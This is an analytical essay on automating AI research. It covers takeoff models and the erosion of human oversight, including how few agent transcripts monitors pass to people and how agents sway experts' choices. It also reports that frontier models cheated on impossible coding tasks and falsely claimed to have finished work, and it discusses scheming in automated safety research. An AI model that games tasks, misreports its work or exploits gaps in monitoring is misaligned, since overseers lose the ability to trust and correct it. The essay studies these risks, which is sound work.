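By METR's estimate, Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled while people still direct most of the research. Theorists disagree about how much faster progress would get if AI systems took over the rest. A takeoff is the rise of AI capabilities from roughly human level to far beyond it, and a fast one might take months instead of decades. Slow steps that nobody has automated would delay a takeoff, but each improvement in AI could help find the next one sooner.

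### The steps that stay slow

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole job can get, as in the earlier example of an agent that did 60 percent of a researcher's work five times faster. If AI makes 80 percent of research work ten times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if AI did that 80 percent instantly, the factor couldn't exceed 5 unless the remaining 20 percent also sped up.

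Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last fifth of the work. If the same tenfold speedup covered 90 percent of the work instead of 80, the overall speedup would rise from 3.6 to about 5.3, and if it covered everything, the overall speedup would be 10.

Anthropic sees Amdahl's law at work in its own backlog of code waiting for human review. But a lab can reduce a backlog, for example by having agents do more of the reviewing. And when experiments become easier to run, researchers can run ten and keep the best, which saves some of the time they used to spend choosing one. The law assumes a fixed mix of tasks, so it describes the first months after a new tool arrives better than the years that follow.

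### When better software finds better software

The law also leaves out feedback, because it treats the AI's speed as given. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI could replace every remote researcher at a frontier company. They hold the number of chips fixed, so all progress has to come from software, which includes algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research work, either because they can run twice as many AI researchers or because the researchers are better by an equivalent amount.

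Progress then depends on a quantity called *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the work done on the problem so far) doubles once. Easy ideas run out, so each doubling of software usually takes more work than the last, but it also doubles the automated workforce. If *r* is 1, the next doubling needs twice the work and there are twice as many workers to do it, so it takes the same time as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work required and progress accelerates, while below 1 progress slows down.

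The table follows Eth and Davidson's illustration, in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

| *r* | Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | First five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 30 days each |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days |

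Even with an *r* of 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that the most capable systems were improving about 64-fold a year when they wrote, counting growth in hardware. So what they call a "fizzle" could look much like the progress people were already used to, except that it would start from AI that can do any researcher's job. With an *r* of 3, the table's pattern would fit an unlimited number of doublings into less than three months, which is impossible because no program can get unlimited work out of a fixed set of chips. *r* has to fall eventually, but nobody knows how far above human level AI would be by then.

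To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast a field's software has improved with how fast research effort in the field has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which measures effort by the number of people publishing papers. Its central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, but these are less relevant because most of that software doesn't use the methods behind today's AI.

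Eth and Davidson then adjust for what such figures leave out. They think improvements made after the main training run might double *r*, and that new capabilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. Their best guess is therefore about 1 to 4. But the data come from years when researchers also had a growing supply of chips, so Eth and Davidson lower the guess to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed supply. That range falls on both sides of the threshold of 1, so it leaves the main question open. The adjustments are also informed guesses, and they change *r* by more than most of the estimates differ from 1.

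Chan and colleagues use newer estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, from September 2026. These come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. All three have wide margins of error, and two of the three include values well below 1. Chan and colleagues turn them into a forecast with a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

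growth rate of software ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

*A* is the quality of the software, λ measures how much extra researchers add, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ/β. Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start with a first doubling of 4.5 months, an estimate of how long training efficiency has recently taken to double. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

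The 17-month estimate could be too long, because the calculation starts at the current pace and gives the lab no immediate benefit from an enormous new workforce. It could also be far too short, because the formula breaks down when progress is very fast. It gives infinite progress two months after the pace has increased tenfold. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that economists have tested such formulas only on growth of a few percent a year. The model is useful for showing the effect of *r*, but it is weak evidence for any particular date.

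The size of the burst would depend on how much room software has left to improve. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Both estimates cover progress from software alone, so growth in chips would add to it.

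To estimate where software would stop improving, the authors asked various people how much more efficient AI could become than the human brain. In a discussion of the paper, one author called these limits "especially speculative" and said the range should have been wider. A wider range would put more probability on an extreme explosion, but also on one that stops early. The 20 percent estimate is therefore better read as a sign that the authors take ten years of progress in one year seriously than as a measured probability.

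### Whether experiments are the limit

Automated researchers would far outnumber the thousands of human researchers that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An agent on RE-Bench uses around 500,000 tokens on up to eight hours of work, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for uncertainty. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. Chips that run these researchers also can't run experiments at the same time.

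The best-known case that the need for experiments would limit progress is Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025). They accept that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if progress depended only on researchers' effort. But they think research also needs experimental data, which ideas can't fully replace. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each increasing by a factor of about three to four a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, though they admit it doesn't show how much.

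Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1 or more, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, labor can help only up to a point. Erdil and Barnett have no estimate for AI research, so they borrow one of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. With equal weights on the two inputs, the usual formula becomes

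pace of research = (½ × labor^−0.43 + ½ × compute^−0.43)^−2.33

If the elasticity of substitution between labor and chips is 0.7, a lab that multiplies its labor by a thousand and keeps the same chips speeds up its research only about 4.5 times, and more labor could never raise that much past 5 times. With an elasticity of 1, which Ryan Greenblatt assumes in his formula for software progress, the same increase in labor would speed up research about 32 times, with no ceiling. Erdil and Barnett conclude that an elasticity of 0.7 would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

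The result depends almost entirely on that borrowed number. If a factory doubles its workers but not its machines, the extra workers mostly wait for a turn. Researchers with too few chips, by contrast, can plan each experiment more carefully, stop a failing run early, or work on methods that need little computing. Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to do all of this. They also point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But labs can predict loss, a measure of a model's error, this way because it changes unusually regularly with scale. A small model is a much poorer guide to whether a technique such as sparse attention will still help in a large one.

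Greenblatt's formula also gives some support to Eth and Davidson's reduction of *r* for fixed hardware. If labor and compute grew at similar rates in the past and labor has an exponent of 0.55, then a historical *r* of 1 to 4 becomes 0.55 to 2.2 with chips held fixed, which is close to the range they guessed. But more efficient software also lets experiments run on less compute, which would undo part of the reduction.

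Whether automating AI research could cause a fast takeoff depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 1,000 experiments a year, each 1 percent the size of its largest training run. Its researchers then make training ten times more efficient. If they can still learn from experiments at the old scale, each now takes a tenth of the compute, so they can run 10,000 a year. But the lab will also use the new methods to train a model that is effectively ten times larger. If an informative experiment must still be 1 percent the size of that model, it takes as much compute as before, and the lab can run only 1,000. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Nobody outside the labs knows whether experiments have to grow this way, but the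 labs could probably tell from their own records.

Erdil and Barnett's other evidence is now weaker. They argued that automating the programming in research had brought only marginal gains, so other tasks must be holding research back. That was a fair reading in early 2025, but METR has since estimated a much larger gain at Anthropic. This doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett's claim about a software-only explosion, because Anthropic kept adding chips over the same period.

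They also expected AI progress to come mainly from more computing infrastructure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has instead dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have usually overestimated the amount. That favors Eth and Davidson, because a loop that runs on software depends on software contributing a great deal to progress.

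But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if Anthropic found its better algorithms by running a great many experiments. In that case, a final training run can use little compute even though the research behind it used a lot, and a lab with no new chips might soon stop making discoveries. Kaplan's account therefore counts against the idea that bigger training runs drive progress, but it doesn't settle how far a lab could get without more compute for research.

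Long training runs could also limit a fast takeoff, since the largest can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms could also shorten the runs. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a lab could make its runs three times shorter and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each run instead takes nine tenths as long, the total is 20 months. Under these assumptions, training time delays an intelligence explosion by some months but doesn't prevent it, though using efficiency gains to shorten runs leaves less for making models smarter.

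### Current forecasts

Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI R&D within a few years and say that full automation in that time deserves to be taken seriously. They extrapolate METR's time horizons, which they say have doubled about every three months since 2024, and project that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that last several months. METR's own, slower doubling time of 131 days gives a similar result. At that rate, a time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 would grow to roughly 1,200 hours by mid-2028, or about seven months of full-time work.

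Changing the doubling time doesn't affect the extrapolation much, but it is less clear that METR's tasks measure the skill that matters. A program can grade every one of these tasks, but a seven-month research project would include many decisions that no program grades. Chan and colleagues also don't think an explosion has begun. They write that AI still contributes too little to research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, though the newest systems are probably getting close.

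Forecasts that assume faster doubling can go wrong quickly. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, works through what would follow if the horizon had started doubling every month. Seven more doublings in 2026 would take it from 87 hours to about 11,000, or more than five years of work. The analysis also puts a one-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. The model then predicts AI able to automate all AI R&D in January 2027, though this isn't the group's own prediction. The analysis warns against expecting the doubling time to stay constant. By October, OpenAI's agents were finishing only 35 percent of delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon of several years. The January date shows how much such a model's output depends on the doubling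 time, which nobody can measure well.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes three possible futures without putting dates on them:

- **Progress stalls.** Models stop improving much, perhaps because good research judgment can't come from more data and compute, or because chips and electricity run short. Today's AI still spreads through the economy. Anthropic considers this unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has slowed down yet.
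- **Gains compound, with people in charge.** AI does most of the development work while people choose directions and judge results. A company of 100 might do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading here.
- **AI builds its successors.** Progress then depends on how much compute is available and how quickly AI finds ways to use it better. People mostly check the results.

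Amdahl's law describes the second future well, because human decisions remain a slow step that AI can't bypass. Eth and Davidson's model applies to the third, where AI has taken over every step and the value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates. Much of the disagreement about takeoff comes from people picturing different futures. Someone who expects human judgment to stay necessary can predict a lasting speedup of three or five times and still agree with everything Eth and Davidson write about full automation.

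In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that full automation is as close as the measured trends suggest. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

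Chan and colleagues cite a more favorable case, in which an automated system's paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though they note that workshops can be somewhat less strict than the main conference. The results are compatible, since agents could be good enough for a workshop and still fall short of what experts accept as real research. Neither result is much evidence about an agent inside a lab, which doesn't have to write papers and only needs to make the next model better. If most progress comes from small fixes, as Anthropic believes, rejected papers are weaker evidence against a takeoff than they seem.

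Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organizations, more than AI's capabilities, to set the pace at which society changes. Even if AI designed many promising drugs, clinical trials would still take years. Anthropic makes a similar point about elections and the long-term effects of medicines. So a fast takeoff could happen inside a few labs while everything else changed slowly. This would be less disruptive at first, but people outside the labs would also have less reason to notice that anything had changed.

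### What the labs' motive changes

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate large parts of ordinary work before it can fully take over research. A takeoff would then be "diffuse and salient", with people seeing jobs disappear across the economy long before AI transformed science. They expect this partly because they think AI companies would earn more by automating office work than by building brilliant AI researchers. By their estimate, formal research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labor productivity since 1988, and the country spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

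That holds for a lab that wants revenue, but a lab that wants to automate AI research values research skill even when nobody pays for it, so it may train its models for AI R&D before office work. Erdil and Barnett also argue that research jobs require more than abstract reasoning, and they find that only 6 of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job rely on it alone. This argument applies poorly to AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers.

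AI systems whose abilities are geared to research could therefore speed up AI progress before most of the economy feels much effect. Governments and the public would then lose the warning that widespread job losses might have given them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) points out that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and they may not get faster when AI progress does.

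Commercial pressure works against this. Google soon had its coding team train Gemini to make presentations as well, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell versions of the same agents that their researchers use. Software companies, at least, can see what such agents do, but not how quickly the agents are speeding up work on the next model.

Outsiders have already learned late about one acceleration. Anthropic's began around the end of 2025, but METR published its assessment only in November 2026, without most of its best evidence. A delay of about a year is tolerable while the pace of progress only doubles. But Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace would be about 2.7 times today's after a year and ten times today's about five months later. By the time an assessment of the slower early months came out a year late, the fastest part would be nearly over.

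Watching how much compute goes into training wouldn't give much warning either. Eth and Davidson expected software progress to make rules based on training compute outdated. Kaplan's figures suggest this has begun, since outsiders overestimated the compute behind models that were already at the frontier. Anthropic says the world can't see what happens inside AI labs. It plans to place evaluators from several outside organizations in the company, which could shorten the delay if they are allowed to report what they find.

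If labs deliberately gave their models a skill profile suited to research, they can choose a different one. A lab could stop training its models on AI research tasks, or shift that effort to medicine or office work. Its competitors could do the same, and all of them would still have useful products to sell. If models have this profile because the skills are easy for them to learn, one lab's restraint would change much less, because ordinary training on code would keep making every lab's models better at research engineering. To avoid this, a lab would have to give up coding agents, which are among its most valuable products.

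A lab's choices probably matter more for some skills than for others. Engineering improves readily at any lab, but research taste depends more on what a lab chooses to build tests for. Research taste is also one of the slow steps that limit a lab's speedup under Amdahl's law. A lab's choices may therefore have little effect on whether research goes three or five times faster, but a considerable effect on whether AI takes over the decisions that still hold it back.

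Anthropic thinks that a pause by a single lab would mostly change which company is in front. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one company or country, whereas one that also needed better chips and more chip factories would spread it across many. If labs believe this, each has a strong reason to fear that another will automate the last steps first, which would make it hard for any one lab to keep holding back alone. Their choices would matter most if they made them together, before any had pulled far ahead.

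## What happens to human oversight

Anthropic says it wants people to direct its research while AI systems do most of the work, but people can only direct work they can check. They are falling behind on checking it, partly because labs have made their agents so good at engineering.

### Why checking falls behind

The generator–verifier gap is the difference in difficulty between producing work and checking that it is good. Solving a sudoku may take an hour, but checking the solution takes a minute. Code used to be a little like this, since a programmer could usually read a colleague's change faster than the colleague had written it. Agents have made writing code much faster, but people still read it at the same speed. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent half an hour a day reviewing a colleague's code. If the colleague now merges eight times as much, the increase Anthropic reports, an equally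 careful review takes four hours a day.

Once agents do most of a lab's research, human review is one of the few slow steps left. The lab can review less carefully, move more people into reviewing, or let agents review each other. Amdahl's law is a reason to let agents review, because the remaining slow steps limit how much the whole process can speed up. A lab that trained its models to code in order to speed up research therefore has the same reason to take people out of review.

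Research conclusions are harder to check than code. An agent might report that sparse attention halves the compute with no loss of accuracy. Tests can confirm that the program runs, but the conclusion is still wrong if the agent tuned the original attention mechanism badly before comparing the two, or if the accuracy tests contained no long documents. A reviewer has to think of these possibilities and may have to run the experiment again, which takes computing power as well as time.

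Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. By oversight they mean understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They think automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a lab can watch them continuously, which no human employee would accept. Agents can also free researchers to spend more time checking. But agents produce more work that needs checking, and if progress speeds up, each decision to train a new model carries higher stakes. Researchers who no longer write code may also lose the detailed knowledge that lets them notice a mistake. Even a lab with enough people to check the work may use their time to build better models instead.

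Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, focus more on lost skills. They argue that long use of automation weakens the skills overseers need, and that the design of current agents gives people few ways to check them. Their position paper draws on research in other fields, so it supports the concern but does not measure the effect inside an AI lab.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less as a result. The participants chose how much to delegate, so other differences between them may explain part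 of these results. Still, a lab that judged researchers by output would tend to reward those who checked least.

### How much agent activity people read

Labs rely mostly on AI monitors to read agents' transcripts and flag suspicious ones. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research estimate that less than 0.01 percent of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. Their OpenAI estimate uses a March 2026 company report, which implies that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 coding sessions went on to further review.

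Anthropic doesn't publish how many transcripts its agents produce, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate the total from the number flagged. The company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or at most one in every million produced.

The calculation uses round numbers from Anthropic and covers only its most-used internal platform. It also counts a transcript of a few lines the same as one of a day's work. OpenAI's figure predates most of the growth in its researchers' use of agents, so the share may have changed. The estimate could be off by a large factor because of these problems, and human review would still be uncommon.

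More importantly, the estimate covers only dedicated safety review, although the summary of the Apollo report describes it as the share of agent activity that people review. Researchers also read what their agents produce during ordinary work, and Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend most of their time waiting for a person. But those researchers are mainly checking whether the experiment worked, so they may not notice that an agent used access it shouldn't have had.

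When people read only a tiny share of transcripts, oversight depends almost entirely on the automated filter. Reading so few isn't alarming in itself, since bank staff don't read every card payment either. Suppose 500 of 50 million transcripts contain serious misbehavior, and the monitors flag 90 percent of those, so that the 100,000 flagged transcripts include 450 serious ones. If people read 50 flagged transcripts at random, they will find a serious one about once a month. To find more, they need AI systems to choose the right 50, and Anthropic uses further filtering and AI summaries for this. But Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or of the human review that follows. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

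Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. US airports already project images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to test them. Apollo has run similar tests on both companies' monitors, so it has some stake in a standard that would require more such tests. Nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers, and without one it is hard to know whether reading 50 transcripts a week achieves much.

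Reviewers also need time to act. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run didn't stop for another two and a half hours. A burst of flags could make such delays much longer. At 50 transcripts a week, Anthropic's reviewers would need almost two years to get through 5,000, although Pistillo and colleagues accept that staff could work faster in an emergency.

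Outside reviewers mostly depend on what the company tells them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review, though it did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. Good oversight would have been a more lasting reason, since the current one will stop applying as the models improve.

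### Whether people decide when they approve

Labs say people will keep the most important decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work and gives advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from coincidences.

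Each participant used Claude Code to analyze data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end its advisory program for farmers. The analysis required four choices with two defensible options each: which measure of yield to use, how to compare farms, which farms to include, and whether to weight farms by production (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

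Participants chose the option their agent favored 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative. Having an opinion beforehand didn't protect people much. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

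The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the options the agent favored along the way were enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. A lab that reserves only the final decision for people may therefore be putting human oversight at the wrong point. By the time a researcher decides whether to scale up sparse attention, an agent may already have influenced which baseline, tests and runs went into the evidence.

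Participants rarely acknowledged the agent's influence. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Surveys that ask researchers how much they rely on AI would probably miss such influence too.

Pistillo and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason to worry that people will rubber-stamp agents' proposals. It is weaker evidence for that than it appears from the 86 percent figure, because both options were always defensible, so following the agent was never a mistake. The experiment doesn't show how often the specialists would have accepted bad advice. They may have benefited from the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 percent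 of those done with it.

The task was also unlike a lab's work. Participants spent about an hour on unfamiliar data about farms, whereas a researcher who has spent months on a project probably has firmer opinions. KIberblick adds that Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. The late registration cannot account for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is a reason to give the smaller findings less weight.

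The experiment shows a loss of independence, which matters more when many teams use the same model. If ten teams choose independently between two equally good methods, they will all agree about 0.2 percent of the time. If they all use a model that favors one method, and each team has an 86 percent chance of following it, all ten will choose that method about 22 percent of the time. Their agreement would look like confirmation, although it came from a single source. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus, including in AI safety reviews. They suggest that agents ask for the person's view first, or present the best case for each option.

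### Who checks automated safety research

Labs argue that automated researchers can also do safety work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls this increasingly important for safety research to keep pace with AI that builds itself. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its 2023 alignment program. The approach depends on someone being able to tell good safety research from bad.

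*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the best evidence for the labs' side. It describes the Anthropic project in which agents reduced ten kinds of misbehavior in other models. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed a method and trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip. Starting from experienced researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results, so they may not need expert guidance on this kind of problem. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, so that the test of each fix would be "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human."

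They made that choice partly in response to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published in May 2026. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated safety research could fail catastrophically even if the agents aren't scheming, that is, secretly pursuing goals of their own.

In one imagined chain of models, each generation helps people estimate how likely the next one is to be scheming. If the probability looks low enough, the lab deploys the new model, which then helps assess its own successor. An estimate that is too optimistic could put a dangerous system in charge of the next assessment.

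In capabilities research, a mistake tends to show up when the next model scores worse than expected. Safety researchers can't release a dangerous system to test a theory, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how well the results apply to the real system, with no known correct answers to check that judgment against.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find than people's. Agents learn to produce research that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are likely to be the ones judges overlook. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents might also one day make correct arguments that no person can follow.

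Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a lab starts out thinking a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. Ten papers then each report a result that is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety rise to 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the odds at about 3 to 1. A lab that treated them as independent would then put the chance of scheming at about one in 59,000 when it should be about one in four. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions.

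The argument that agents' errors escape notice is stronger than the evidence for it. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such tasks in 29 percent of samples. These figures show that agents oversell their work, but they count only the cases that people caught. Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers miss more errors in agents' safety research than in people's. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a good test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

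The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can do research that has a clear standard of success. Chen and colleagues write that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, citing Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also call their benchmarks proxies for how models behave in real use, and they didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. A person still has to judge whether the benchmark used to check an agent's work measures the right thing.

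How much a lab risks depends on what it uses the agents for. If agents search for better training methods and people test the resulting model with checks the agents had no part in, the lab can benefit even if half the methods fail. If agents also write the assessment that decides whether to deploy the model, no later check is likely to catch an error before it does harm. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strong against the second use but fairly weak against the first. But a lab in a hurry has a reason to automate the assessment too, because it is another slow step that people still control.

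Agents could make more of these judgments for people if they were better at them. But on the safety proposals Baig and colleagues used, the best model agreed with experienced researchers much less often than other researchers did. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to improve such judgment. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to the harder task, but nobody can confirm that it has without a way to check that task. The other is to break a hard judgment into easier pieces, but some pieces will still need judgment, and current methods for combining the pieces don't handle evidence that shares hidden assumptions.

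Safety research may therefore gain less from the same agents than capabilities research does. Chan and colleagues warn that this could happen because safety is harder to measure. Suppose a program can score the results of 80 percent of capabilities research but only 30 percent of safety research, and agents triple the speed of the scorable parts. Capabilities research would then go about 2.1 times as fast as before, and safety research only 1.25 times. The gap would widen even at a lab that gave its safety and capabilities researchers the same agents and wanted safety to keep up.

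### Thresholds and what labs could measure

The three leading labs all have safety frameworks that treat automated research as a danger, but they define it differently. Anthropic's threshold, which it says it has met, is a doubling of the pace of progress with AI as a substantial cause. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024, and "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of full automation would be several months in which each generation of models takes a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024.

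Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. AI reaches one if it substantially accelerates AI progress compared with historical rates, and the other if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

A company could be close to one of these thresholds, or past it, and still be far from another. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is close to Anthropic's threshold of a factor of two but well below OpenAI's factor of five. The baselines also differ, so the same number would mean different things at different companies. Thresholds based on speed also register acceleration late, because a lab needs months of results to be sure that progress has sped up.

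A threshold marks the point at which a company should add safeguards, and the company decides whether those safeguards are sufficient. The threshold doesn't by itself limit how much research AI agents do. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but Anthropic hasn't said which ones.

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures that would give earlier and more detailed information. The table lists those most relevant to oversight, along with two from Pistillo and colleagues.

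| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether agents help decide on large training runs or releases | A person may formally approve what an agent chose |
| Researchers' use of time | How many hours people still spend checking | Hours don't measure care |
| Lists of agents' permissions | What agents may do without asking | Agents may not use all of their permissions |
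| Subversion incidents | How often agents act against their instructions | Better monitoring makes the count go up |
| Reviews of past oversight | How often errors got through | Finds only errors that later came to light |
| Planted flaws | What monitors and people both miss | Reviewers take more care when they suspect a test |
| Time to review and repair | How long a problem continues after an agent causes it | Covers only problems that somebody notices |

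Chan and colleagues think the first three measures would be easiest for companies to start with. Looking back at how well oversight worked would take the most effort but come closest to showing whether people can still check the work. They recommend reading the measures together, because frequent use of AI in important decisions is much more worrying if errors are also getting through. Some of the numbers would be commercially sensitive, so they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals.

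Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research. Pistillo and colleagues point out that an average like this can hide a line of research in which agents lead every task. If Anthropic had 100 equal projects, Claude might lead about a quarter of the work in each, with people involved throughout, or it might lead all the work in 26 of them and none in the rest. In the second case, 26 research programs would already be nearly self-directed. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report any line of research that agents lead from start to finish.

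### Limits on the models researchers use

Labs have also begun to restrict their own use of agents. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment.

If a company waits two weeks before using a new model for research, safety staff can study the model before it helps to build the next one. The wait probably slows the company only a little, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 10 percent faster, waiting 14 days loses about a day and a half of progress at the old pace. The loss would be greater if each model brought a much larger improvement, but that is also when the time to study it would be most useful. Whether the wait improves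 oversight depends on what safety staff can learn in two weeks, and slow or subtle problems may take longer to appear.

A research organization may respond to a stricter limit on some models by shifting computing power to others. According to data from OpenAI, restrictions in August 2026 cut one class of models' use of computing power by 59.2 percent, and other models absorbed about 85 percent of the decline. For every 100 units the restricted class had been using, it lost about 59 and other models gained about 50, so total use fell by only about 9 units.

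This is close to a natural experiment, because the restrictions changed which models people could use while the demand for agents' work remained. It suggests that limiting one model does little to reduce automation when good substitutes are available. OpenAI may still have reduced the risk a good deal while giving up little research, if the restricted models were more dangerous than their replacements.

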